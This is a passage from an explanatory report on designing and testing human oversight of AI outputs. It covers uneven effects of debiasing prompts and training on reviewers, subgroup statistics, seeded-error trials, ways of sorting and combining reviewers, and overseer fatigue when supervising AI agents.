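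The effect did seem to vary with cognitive flexibility, a questionnaire measure of how readily people adapt to new information and consider alternatives (p = 0.021). Scores ran from 3 to 7, and rewording significantly increased openness among people who scored below 4.83. The gain was 0.19 points at one standard deviation below the average score, with an estimated loss of 0.10 points at one standard deviation above it.

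The data here support a gain for some people but not a loss for others. The loss was not significant (p = 0.257), and the reported figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.27 to 0.07. A chart of this result would show a line crossing zero, but that is not evidence of a sign reversal, because any sloped straight line crosses zero somewhere. Even the gain is doubtful. Feroz and Kunst tested three traits on four outcomes, and this was the only significant interaction of the twelve. If no real interactions existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Feroz and Kunst themselves say the interaction is hard to distinguish from chance.

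Their second experiment, with almost twice as many people, found no sign that cognitive flexibility mattered. It wasn't an exact repeat, because the AI had rewritten the headlines more thoroughly. General trust in the media now seemed to matter. Rewriting increased openness mainly among people with low trust, and the effect faded as trust rose but did not significantly reverse.

### Searching among many traits

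The more traits researchers test, the more false positives they will find. Data Colada gives the mock example of a disappointed researcher who splits the sample by the age of people's fathers and gets p = 0.048. A simple protection is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. With twelve tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.004, and the cognitive flexibility result (p = 0.021) would not pass. In experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, one comparison suggested a backfire (p = 0.022). People who had read a correction of a claim about Marmite believed the claim more than uncorrected people had at the start. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of claims.

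Naming one or two traits in advance is better still, because it leaves more statistical power to test each. When researchers don't know which traits matter, they can use a causal forest, a machine-learning method that builds many decision trees. Each tree divides people by traits such as experience or trust in AI, to separate those with large effects from those with small ones. The method uses one part of the data to choose the divisions and another to estimate the effect in each resulting group, so chance differences that influenced the choice don't also inflate the estimate. Averaging the trees gives a predicted effect for any combination of traits.

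The method needs large samples, often thousands of people, and most experiments on overseers have had a few hundred at most. A forest is most useful for producing a hypothesis. Researchers could use it to identify the 10% of overseers with the worst predicted effects, then recruit new people with the same traits and randomly assign them to work with or without the prompt. If the new people did no worse with the prompt, the first result was probably noise.

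### Groups that create a false reversal

Even one carefully chosen moderator can produce a false subgroup effect if researchers measure it badly. Suppose reviewers judge 20 practice answers, then all get a prompt that has no effect. Their average accuracy is 70%, and their true abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points. With only 20 answers, chance adds about as much variation to scores as ability does, so on average only about half of a reviewer's distance from the mean reflects ability. Reviewers who scored 90% in practice will average about 80% on the next set, and those who scored 50% will average about 60%.

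This is regression to the mean, and it looks like a sign reversal in which the prompt lowers the best reviewers' scores by 10 points and raises the worst reviewers' scores by 10. A comparison group that doesn't get the prompt reveals the mistake, because its strong and weak reviewers will show the same changes. The practice answers used to classify people must also be separate from the answers in the trial. If researchers use the trial's own unprompted items instead, anyone who was lucky on those items will seem both more able and more harmed by the prompt.

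Measuring a trait after people have seen the prompt can also make a prompt that has no effect on accuracy appear to help some reviewers and harm others. Suppose half of the reviewers are strong, with 80% accuracy, and half are weak, with 60%. Without the prompt, the strong reviewers report high confidence afterwards and the weak ones report low confidence. The prompt changes nobody's accuracy, but it unsettles people so much that their confidence is no longer related to their ability. With the prompt, confident and unconfident reviewers therefore both average 70%. If researchers compared people with the same reported confidence, the prompt would appear to have lowered confident reviewers' accuracy by 10 points and raised unconfident reviewers' accuracy by 10.

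Random assignment can't prevent this, because the prompt has changed who counts as confident, but measuring confidence before the prompt would. Stable traits are less at risk than passing states such as confidence. The meal experiment measured one such trait, need for cognition, partway through. Feroz and Kunst also measured cognitive flexibility after people had read all ten headlines, but any distortion was probably small because everyone had read a mixture of original and reworded headlines.

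## How should evaluator training be tested for uneven effects?

Unlike a prompt, which appears at every judgment, training happens only once. The effect of training therefore has to last without on-screen reminders and transfer to errors and tasks that the course didn't cover.

Training also needs a different experiment from the one used for prompts. Researchers can compare the same person with and without a prompt only if the prompt's effect doesn't carry over after it is removed. The effects of training are meant to last, so researchers have to train some people and not others, which requires a larger sample.

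### A game and a video

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that training can reduce bias, from two experiments. In the first, 243 people took a test of three biases, including confirmation bias. The researchers then randomly assigned them to play a detective game for about an hour or watch a half-hour video. The game and the video both explained the biases and suggested remedies, but only the game showed people how biased their own decisions had been and let them practise with feedback. Participants took a second version of the test immediately afterwards, and 196 took a third version online eight weeks later. The second experiment covered three other biases, including anchoring, and had a 12-week follow-up.

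The table shows how far bias fell from the first test, in standard deviations.

| | Game, at once | Game, weeks later | Video, at once | Video, weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, all three biases | 1.68 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Confirmation bias only | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Second experiment, all three biases | 1.74 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 1.07 |
| Anchoring only | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

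These are large effects for a single session. Players also improved on forms of confirmation bias that the game hadn't taught, and were still 0.65 standard deviations better on them after eight weeks. But because every participant received some training, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from taking a similar test again. The game's advantage over the video in the first experiment is firmer evidence, because both groups took the same tests. Morewedge and colleagues report no test of whether some kinds of people gained more than others.

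### An unannounced test

People who have just had a lesson on bias may guess what a test of bias is for. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, avoided this by hiding the test in an ordinary course. They offered the detective game to graduate business students in Paris, who also had to solve a case about a motor-racing team in one of their classes. Nobody told the students that the case was connected to the game. The case favoured staying in a race, but students who compared two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold.

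Of the 182 students who had already played the training game, 58.8% made the wrong choice, which was to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not played it. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 24 points. The original abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* described trained students as 29% less likely to make the wrong choice. The journal's current abstract gives 19%, which matches the percentages above.

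The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Among students who had played up to 11 days earlier, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had played 43 to 52 days earlier. The difference isn't significant, but the second group had only 57 students. Its rate was 9 points lower than that of untrained students, which could also be due to chance.

Students picked their own training sessions, so the better decision-makers might have signed up earlier. The trained group did score higher on cognitive reflection. The effect remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this and for grades, and when they compared only students who had trained within a few days before or after the case. These checks make self-selection a less likely explanation, but they don't show who benefited, and the sample was too small to find out. If the 290 students were split in half, the effect of training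 would have to differ by over 30 points between the halves to be reliably detectable.

The case also had only one right answer, the cautious one, so a course that made students reluctant to take any risk would have scored just as well. The researchers found that lower confidence didn't explain the result, but they didn't include a second case in which racing was the better choice. Without one, the experiment can't show whether training made students too cautious, so a PsyPost article is premature in presenting the result as reassurance that training doesn't make people overcorrect. The article does acknowledge that the result comes from one field experiment and needs repeating elsewhere.

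*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) included the missing check for general scepticism. The study compared 113 students who took a semester of critical thinking with 284 who took other philosophy courses. Students rated how strongly a set of facts supported a conclusion, from 1 to 7. Some arguments were faulty, such as one that credited a new law with a fall in crime merely because the fall came afterwards. Two others were sound, and students who had simply become more sceptical would have rated those lower too.

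Trained students' ratings of the faulty argument about crime fell by 1.7 points relative to the comparison group's. Their ratings of a sound causal argument fell by 0.3 points, which was not significant, though the data are compatible with a fall of up to about 0.75. So the course mostly taught students to tell good arguments from bad ones. Large benefits were still visible 16 months later, but by then only 28 trained students remained in the study. Students had also chosen their own courses, and Bishop and colleagues leave open whether the benefit varies with traits such as numeracy.

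### Courses on checking AI

Trials of training for people who use AI have had less encouraging results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned high-school seniors to a comparison group or to read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and the text did not significantly reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary, the text did make students ignore more of the correct advice, which would have made them less accurate overall.

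Urging people to be suspicious may have a similar effect. In two image-classification experiments by Peters and Scharlau, calls for scepticism towards an AI's advice did not improve performance and tended to worsen it, according to a summary by their research centre, TRR 318.

Practice may work better than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. Pupils discussed faults in chatbot answers and practised improving their own questions. Two days later, they and an untrained group solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question, and half of these questions lacked important information. Trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the poor questions, compared with 66.7% for untrained pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up 59.2% of the time, compared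 with 27.9%. They also scored slightly higher (11.4 against 10.3 out of 20), but were not significantly better at telling good suggested questions from poor ones (a *d′* of 0.53 against 0.28).

The school assigned whole classes to groups according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The untrained group had only one session to attend, so it couldn't lose pupils in this way. If the excluded pupils were weaker or less interested, leaving them out would have made the workshop look more effective than it was.

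Reported differences by expertise are mostly about who relies on AI, not who benefits from training. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors wrongly answered 66% of the questions that the AI had mislabeled, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online. When the AI also gave its reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

### Building a test from seeded errors

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build and score a set of seeded errors. The researchers asked 20 professionals at a large technology company to review two pieces of work presented as an AI agent's. Without using AI, participants edited a plan for analysing how employees use an AI assistant and wrote a critique of a notebook containing code, results and commentary. The researchers had planted eight defects and written down exactly what was wrong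 in each case.

| Seeded defect | Where it appeared | Caught by (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Removes people who never used the assistant, so nobody can calculate an adoption rate | Plan and notebook | 14 |
| Measures adoption in only one way | Plan and notebook | 12 |
| Compares departments but not levels of seniority | Plan and notebook | 12 |
| Presents correlations to managers as a bar chart | Plan and notebook | 8 |
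| Treats any correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | Plan and notebook | 5 |
| Uses a chart axis that makes tiny correlations look large | Notebook | 3 |
| Describes steps that the code does not carry out | Notebook | 0 |
| Never states that the correlations were close to zero | Notebook | 0 |

One of the researchers counted a catch only if it appeared in the participant's written words. This prevents generous guesses about what the participant meant, but having a second person score the work independently would have shown how consistent the judgments were.

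Readers could spot the first five defects from the text alone, but the last three required checking a claim against the code or the figures. In the notebook, participants made 28 of 100 possible catches on the first five and 3 of 60 on the last three. A single total would hide this difference. It would also hide whether a course had improved people's reading but not their checking. The two defects that nobody caught can show improvement after training but not harm, because their catch rate can't fall below zero.

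Unlike Ghosh and colleagues, Ma and colleagues scored no error-free work, so someone who objected to everything would have had a perfect score.

The sample is also far too small to settle questions about subgroups. It had eight experts and 12 novices, and only one expert had low trust in AI. Suppose five experts and five novices caught a defect. The experts' catch rate would be 21 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval would range from about 23 points lower to 64 points higher. Since nobody received training, even a clear gap would show only which group performed better. Ma and colleagues call their findings hypothesis-generating. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, another study with 20 participants, found that training level seemed to protect radiology residents strongly against automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), and it also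 calls for larger samples to confirm the result.

### A trial with 300 evaluators

Suppose a company employs 300 evaluators to check an AI's answers about leases, and 90% of those answers are right. The company wants to know whether a two-hour course helps the evaluators and whether it harms any of them.

To limit false positives, the company first chooses only two traits that might change the course's effect, knowledge of lease law and reliance on AI, and writes down which groups it expects to gain or lose. Two weeks before the course, all 300 evaluators take a short law test and judge 60 AI answers, half of them wrong. Reliance is the share of wrong answers they accept, and baseline skill is their accuracy on all 60. The company doesn't use these answers again. It measures reliance from evaluators' judgments because people may misjudge how much they rely on AI. In the study by Ma and colleagues,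 seven of the 12 novices described themselves as more involved when working with AI than they turned out to be.

The company then divides the evaluators into four strata by whether they are above or below the median on each moderator. Within each stratum, it randomly assigns half to the course and half to an unrelated course of the same length. This keeps the trained and untrained groups balanced on both moderators. The analysis should still use people's full scores, since the cut-offs are only for balancing the groups and defining subgroups if harm appears. Colleagues may pass on what they learn, which would make the course look less effective. Assigning whole offices instead of individuals would prevent this but make the estimates less precise.

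To build the test, specialists take answers they have confirmed are correct and make a second version of each with one error, such as a notice period of one month instead of three. Each evaluator sees only one version. The company mixes 200 of these answers into two weeks of ordinary work, 20 with errors and 180 without, to match the AI's real error rate. Evaluators know that the company sometimes plants test answers, but not which ones. The company removes the planted answers before anything reaches a client. A catch counts only if the evaluator rejects the answer and points to the error. The company also counts wrongful rejections. The people who score the responses don't know who took the course.

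Eight weeks later, the evaluators judge another 200 answers, with no reminder of the course. Some of these answers contain kinds of error that the course didn't cover. The evaluators also check answers about insurance policies, to see whether the training transfers to a new task. The delayed test without help is needed because evaluators who do well right after training, or with help, may do worse later on their own. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged claims more accurately while talking to a chatbot, but their accuracy without it fell over the following four weeks.

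The company keeps everyone in their assigned group, including people who skipped the course, and tries to test them all. In the first game experiment, about a fifth of participants were missing after eight weeks. A similar loss in this trial would make its estimates less precise, and could hide harm if the people who struggled were the ones who left.

### What 300 people can reveal

When each evaluator reviews 20 errors, chance alone gives individual catch rates a standard deviation of about 11 points. If evaluators' true catch rates also have a standard deviation of 15 points, the total is about 19. For wrongful rejections, a true standard deviation of 6 points gives a total of about 6.4, because chance adds less variation when each evaluator reviews 180 sound answers. Putting these totals into the power formulas given earlier gives the smallest effects that the trial has an 80% chance of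 detecting.

| Comparison | Catch rate | Wrongful rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect, all 300 people | 6 points | 2 points |
| Effect among 150 people, such as those with less legal knowledge | 9 points | 3 points |
| Effect in a group of 60 | 14 points | 5 points |
| Difference in effect between two halves | 12 points | 4 points |

If the course raised the catch rate by 8 points in one half and lowered it by 6 in the other, the trial would probably detect the 14-point difference, but it would have only about an even chance of showing that the course lowered the second half's catch rate. If the halves gained 8 and 2 points, the trial would detect the difference less than a third of the time. The trial could not realistically identify which individuals the course harmed, or test combinations of traits, such as experienced lawyers who distrust AI and work part-time.

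### Improvement scores and course ratings

The company should compare only the groups it defined before the course, and not divide the trained evaluators afterward into those who improved and those who didn't to look for what the improvers have in common. Some evaluators will seem to improve and others to get worse even if the course does nothing. Suppose everyone's true catch rate is 50% before and after, and each test contains 20 errors. By chance, the third who improve most will seem to gain about 17 percentage points on average, and the bottom third will seem to lose as much. Regression to the mean will also make a low first score look like a sign that someone benefits from training.

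Trainees need to be tested, not just asked what they thought of the course. The doctors who liked the SLOW checklist felt more accurate, but its trial found no benefit. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants in a role-play about how language models learn rated their own AI literacy higher than a comparison group did, but that doesn't show they would catch more errors. Clerc and colleagues found practically no correlation (0.01) between what pupils reported about their use of AI and how well they did on the science problems.

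Trainees' opinions of a course may also be misleading in different ways for different groups, so the group that rates it highest could be one it harmed. In Ma and colleagues' study, professionals who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their finished work (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with how they had used AI, but their work was not measurably better. *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, from Neuroscience News, describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance more than novices did.

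Even a test of what people learned can be misleading about which training reduces bias more. In the first game experiment, people who watched the video became better at naming and recognising biases than people who played the game (69 against 59 out of 100), but the players showed less bias in their own judgments.

### When to stop the roll-out

Before the trial begins, the company has to decide how large a loss in any group would stop it from giving everyone the course. As a single score, it can use the net benefit described earlier, again counting a missed error as ten wrongful rejections. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the net benefit per answer changes by

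10 × 0.1 × *g* − 0.9 × *l* = *g* − 0.9*l*,

where *g* is the rise in the catch rate and *l* the rise in the wrongful rejection rate. A course that adds 8 points to the first and 3 to the second scores 8 − 2.7 = +5.3.

A rule to stop only if some group shows a statistically significant loss would miss a true loss of 5 points in a group of 150 about half of the time, even with a one-sided test at the 5% level. This assumes that the two rates vary independently between people, which gives this score a standard error of about 3.2 points.

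A safer rule requires evidence that the course is not seriously harmful. The company could decide not to risk a loss of 5 points or more in any of its four groups, the upper and lower halves on each moderator. It would approve the course for a group only if the eight-week estimate, minus 1.645 standard errors, is above −5. For a group of 150, the estimate must be at least +0.3. A course that truly causes a 5-point loss in the group has a 5% chance of passing, while one that truly produces a 5-point gain has a 93% chance.

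This caution means that some good courses will fail. A course that adds 5 points for everybody has at least a 75% chance of passing in all four groups, so the company would wrongly hold back up to a quarter of such courses. Smaller groups also need a larger gain to pass. A group of 60 would have to show a gain of at least 3.3 points, because with so few people the trial can't otherwise rule out a loss of 5 points.

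## What should an oversight protocol do when one prompt does not suit everyone?

A company that finds a prompt harms some of its reviewers could show it only to people who benefit, or only with certain outputs. It could also stop using prompts and instead change the task, the reviewers or the number of people who check each output.

### What sorting people is worth

Suppose the property firm's reviewers fall into two equal groups, and a prompt raises accuracy by 6 percentage points in one and lowers it by 4 in the other. Prompting everyone raises average accuracy by 1 point. If the firm knew exactly who gains and prompted only them, the average would rise by 3 points.

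In practice the firm would have to rely on a questionnaire or test that puts a share *s* of each group in the right place. The average change is then

½ × *s* × 6 − ½ × (1 − *s*) × 4 = 5*s* − 2.

| Who gets the prompt | Average change in accuracy | Share of all reviewers harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +1 point | 50% |
| People picked by a questionnaire that is right 60% of the time | +1 point | 20% |
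| People picked by a questionnaire that is right 75% of the time | +1.75 points | 12.5% |
| Exactly the people who gain | +3 points | 0% |

The weaker questionnaire harms fewer people than prompting everyone does, but the average result is the same. In general, if one group gains *g* and the other loses *h*, sorting beats prompting everyone only when *s* is above *g*/(*g* + *h*), and beats prompting nobody only when *s* is above *h*/(*g* + *h*).

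Giving everyone the same prompt requires no information about staff, and it is the right policy for two of the three patterns of uneven effect. If the groups gained 8 and 2 points, withholding the prompt from the second group would cut the average gain from 5 points to 4. If they gained 8 and 0, sorting would save the second group some time but wouldn't make anyone more accurate. Sorting improves accuracy only when there is a sign reversal, the pattern with the least evidence. The firm would also struggle to confirm a reversal among its own staff. If scores varied as much as in the earlier sample-size examples, it would need a trial of about 880 reviewers for an 80% chance of confirming the 4-point loss.

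### Sorting by questionnaire

A questionnaire is easy to run, and staff can fill it in before they have made any mistakes. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental case for using one, although it tested a change in the AI's behaviour rather than a debiasing prompt. In the experiment, 455 people made eight personal-finance decisions, each time choosing an option before seeing the AI's response. The AI gave a randomly chosen group no advice on two of the first six decisions. Participants in this group read in their instructions that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. Everyone got sound advice on the last two decisions.

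Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, the AI's earlier silences raised the share of advice accepted from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, the share fell from 73.4% to 68.1%. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.016). But the fall was about 1.2 standard errors from zero, short of the 1.645 that Gail and Simon's test requires, so the experiment doesn't establish that the silences had opposite effects in the two groups. It also measured acceptance rather than accuracy. Each question had two equally good answers, and someone who switched from one to the other counted as accepting the advice.

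The main objection to questionnaires is that they predict behaviour poorly. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people solved logic puzzles with an AI's help. How often they followed wrong advice in the first half of a session predicted how often they did so in the second half, but correlated only marginally with personality traits. The same team later ran two more experiments. Need for cognition and openness predicted overreliance in the first, but not significantly in the second. Actively open-minded thinking, measured only in the second, did predict it. None of this shows whether a trait predicts who benefits from a prompt, which is what the firm needs to know.

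Sorting staff by personality also raises problems of fairness and privacy. Reviewers given extra prompts will work more slowly, and a manager may hold that against them. Staff who realise this can change their answers to the questionnaire. The questionnaire may also sort some people less accurately than others. If it sorted 80% of native speakers correctly but only 60% of other staff, perhaps because its negatively worded statements are confusing, the formula above gives an average gain of 2 points for native speakers and 1 point for the rest.

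The firm could also use the answers for other purposes, such as personalising arguments. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that personalised arguments moved people towards an AI's advice without changing how they rated the AI. The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to allocate tasks by personal traits or to monitor workers' performance. Software that assigned prompts by personality might fall into that category and so need human oversight of its own.

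### Sorting by record

Seeded errors avoid some of these problems because they show what a person does with wrong advice. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, gave people 20 minutes to solve as many puzzles as they could. Each puzzle asked which medicine would treat a fictional alien, and an AI often recommended one. In the first experiment, with 147 people, the researchers planted puzzles with wrong recommendations. Using people's responses to two of these, they could classify them as relying heavily or lightly on the AI with 92% accuracy. Adding personality scores and response times did not improve the accuracy. The figure may be too high, because the researchers appear to have included the planted puzzles in the reliance rate they were predicting.

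In the second experiment, the researchers used two planted puzzles to sort 526 people into heavy and light reliers. They had designed a different version of the AI's help for each group. The heavy reliers' version hid the recommendation whenever the AI was uncertain, while the light reliers' version always showed a recommendation, usually before the person answered. Some people got their own group's version and some got the other group's. The rest either saw a recommendation first on every puzzle or got a random mixture of help. The table shows people's accuracy minus the AI's, in percentage points.

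| Version of the AI's help | Heavy reliers | Light reliers |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for heavy reliers | +3 | +8 |
| Designed for light reliers | −3 | +5 |
| Recommendation first on every puzzle | −3 | +9 |
| Random mixture | −10 | +9 |

Heavy reliers did significantly better with their own version than with any other. Across all participants, however, giving people the version for their group made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.11). This may be because, as the table shows, light reliers did at least as well with the heavy reliers' version as with their own, and worked faster with it. If everyone had received that version, average accuracy would have been about 6 points above the AI's, compared with about 4 points when each group got its own. These averages are too uncertain to show that one version for everyone is better, but they don't suggest that sorting people helped.

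Early help can also change how people use the AI later. In an exploratory analysis, light reliers who got their own version followed 41% of the AI's wrong recommendations in the second half of the session, while those who got the random mixture followed 18%. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the mixture taught people to check the AI's answers. A firm that sorts its reviewers in their first week may therefore contribute to the overreliance it is trying to manage.

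Other researchers adjust the help continuously. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built a tool that tries different kinds of support and learns which works for each person. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) adapted an AI's help to the user's trust at that moment, and found that well-timed forced pauses reduced overreliance. A system like this could stop prompting someone who no longer needs prompts, but it has to record and score everything the person does.

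### Prompting on some outputs and not others

The heavy reliers' version worked by hiding the AI's recommendation or showing it, depending on the puzzle. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had earlier found much the same thing in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, when they tried to adapt help to need for cognition. They asked people which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from past results which action works best. From 142 people's decisions, the program learned when to show a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, a button that revealed both, or nothing.

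In experiments with 316 and 964 new people, this adaptive help made both high and low scorers on the need-for-cognition scale more accurate than giving them a recommendation and explanation on every question. In each experiment, one group was also more accurate than the AI: the high scorers in the first (75% versus 71%) and the low scorers in the second (77% versus 73%). Yet the help the program chose to improve accuracy did not differ reliably between high and low scorers (p = 0.10). Most of the benefit seems to have come from withholding help when the AI was wrong.

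In the same data, when people had to click a button to see the AI's recommendation, those low in need for cognition did so 21% of the time, compared with 52% for those high in the trait. If people treated optional prompts the same way, those who least like thinking would rarely see them.

In both the alien and the exercise experiments, the researchers treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong. No real organisation has a signal that accurate, and one that did could find the errors without overseers. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of what an organisation would achieve.

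A much weaker signal could still be useful. In the earlier example, a prompt raises the catch rate by 20 points and the wrongful rejection rate by 5, and the AI is right on 95% of 10,000 outputs. Suppose a warning signal flags 1,000 of these outputs, including half of the 500 errors. Prompting reviewers only on flagged outputs catches 50 more errors and rejects about 38 more correct answers. If a missed error again counts as ten wrongful rejections, the net benefit is about 462, which is almost 90% of the 525 the firm would get from prompting on everything, with a tenth of the prompts.

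High stakes are another reason to show a prompt, and they are often easier to recognise than errors. The firm already knows that a wrong notice period costs more than a misspelt street name. Preventing a costly error justifies more false alarms, so the same prompt can be worthwhile for notice periods but a waste of time for street names.

Reviewers may take the absence of a prompt as a sign that the output is safe, which would make the half of the errors outside the flagged outputs harder to catch than before. I know of no direct test of this, but something similar happened in the 2023 puzzle experiments. Without time pressure, people who saw the AI's recommendation on only some puzzles relied on it more than people who saw it every time. *When not to help* (2025) is more optimistic, reporting 91% correct decisions when AI advice was well timed and 85% when it was constant. But the people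 were simulated, and the result depends on the model's assumption that constant advice makes people less engaged. Showing prompts on a random sample of unflagged outputs would make the absence of a prompt less reassuring.

### Making errors easier to see

A protocol can change the task itself, so that no one has to decide who needs a prompt. For example, it can show the relevant clauses of the lease beside the AI's answer, as suggested earlier. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite work in which breaking a data analysis into editable steps and assumptions helped people verify an AI's output and correct its course. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues recommend showing a finished batch of changes beside the original and having software do the checks that need no judgment.

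Specific guidance on where to look can help untrained reviewers. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a paper on people who check face recognition matches, cites evidence that telling inexperienced reviewers to focus on particular facial features can make them more accurate.

But whoever selects the evidence can leave something out. If the AI missed the overriding clause, a display generated by the same AI will probably leave it out too. The reviewer may then feel reassured by a page that looks complete, as the Berlin students were by incomplete lists of diagnoses. The firm should therefore test a new display with seeded errors that the display fails to highlight.

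### Choosing the reviewers

Differences in skill between reviewers may matter more than differences in how they respond to a prompt. If reviewers' long-run accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, keeping the half who score best on a 20-answer test would raise average accuracy by about 5.6 points, or about 6.9 with a 60-answer test. Targeting the prompt perfectly would raise it by 3 points. But selecting reviewers this way would leave half as many people to do the same amount of work.

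David Dobolyi and colleagues gave a standard face-recognition test to nearly 4,000 people and compared their judgments with those of six face recognition systems, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). People varied widely in their ability to tell faces apart, and the systems agreed most with the people who scored highest. Dobolyi concludes that organisations need to measure how good a person is at the task, just as they would for an AI model.

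The choice is harder because skilled people and algorithms tend to agree. A reviewer who sees faces much as the algorithm does may be excellent on average but share some of its mistakes. The study measured agreement, so it doesn't show who catches the most false matches. According to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, how well people catch them also depends on the algorithm and its security settings. A test for selecting reviewers should therefore use the actual system's mistakes, along with enough correct matches to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them.

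Years of experience may not be an adequate substitute for a test. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. The AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth by about 2 to 3 percentage points on average. But in 38 of the 560 assisted judgments (7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of an important 25% cut-off ended up on the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also fell. In 29 others, correct advice moved an expert to the correct side.

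The researchers call that 7% an automation bias rate, but it probably includes some ordinary inconsistency, since experts rarely give the same estimate twice and no comparison group repeated the task without AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), experts' reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. The scale counts movement towards both good and bad advice, so this doesn't show that more experienced experts were better at telling them apart. A ten-second countdown raised reliance by 0.06, so a hospital that chose more experienced reviewers to reduce reliance could cancel that reduction by rushing them.

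### Combining independent reviewers

A second or third opinion can improve decisions even if nobody knows which reviewer is best, but the benefit depends on how the firm combines the opinions. In the table, each reviewer is assumed to catch 50% of wrong outputs, wrongly reject 10% of correct ones, and make mistakes independently of the others.

| Rule for rejecting an output | Catch rate | Wrongful rejection rate | Accuracy, AI right 75% of the time | Accuracy, AI right 95% of the time |
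|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer rejects it | 50% | 10% | 80.0% | 88.0% |
| Either of two reviewers rejects it | 75% | 19% | 79.5% | 80.7% |
| At least two of three reviewers reject it | 50% | 2.8% | 85.4% | 94.8% |

When missed errors would have serious consequences, it works well to reject an output if either of two reviewers objects. A majority vote of three reviewers improves accuracy by avoiding false alarms, but it catches no more errors than one reviewer. If each reviewer caught 40% of the errors, the majority would catch 35%.

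Real reviewers are unlikely to be fully independent, because they see the same AI output and tend to make the same mistakes. This may have happened in the groups of three studied by Shi and colleagues. At least one reviewer should therefore judge the case before seeing the AI's answer. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025), which combines human and machine judgments of faces, cites research in which pairs matched unfamiliar faces better than individuals.

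Reviewers can form independent judgments and still talk to each other. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, an essay on human oversight, Banks (2026) argues that professional expertise depends on contact with colleagues and that AI which sounds certain may discourage people from asking for advice. The essay does not test these claims experimentally. A sensible compromise is for reviewers to record their judgments separately, then discuss any disagreements.

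### Does overseeing agents wear the overseer down?

All of these options rely on reviewers keeping their ability to do the job over time. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that they will, at least when they supervise AI agents, and sum up the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that agents carry out long chains of actions faster than people can follow, and that the person approving each step is usually also the person who wants the task finished. As agents need less help, users get less practice at the work and lose track of what the system is doing, so they are least prepared to step in when something unusual goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983.

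If they are right, prompts alone are a weak remedy. A question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" helps only someone who still has the knowledge and attention to answer it. It also adds to the reading that tires people out. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise coding agents, warns that additional oversight aids involve trade-offs between workload and understanding of the system. Sorting people by whether a prompt helps them would be unreliable too, because a reviewer who benefits in January might have lost the necessary skill by June.

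Mitchell and colleagues therefore treat prompts as one part of a larger system. They recommend fewer but more important approvals, regular practice without AI, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. They also want organisations to keep the role of overseer separate from anyone who benefits when the output is approved. They suggest that missing a seeded error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, rather than being used to sort people. These responses make sense whatever kind of person missed the error. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may learn to score well without overseeing any better.

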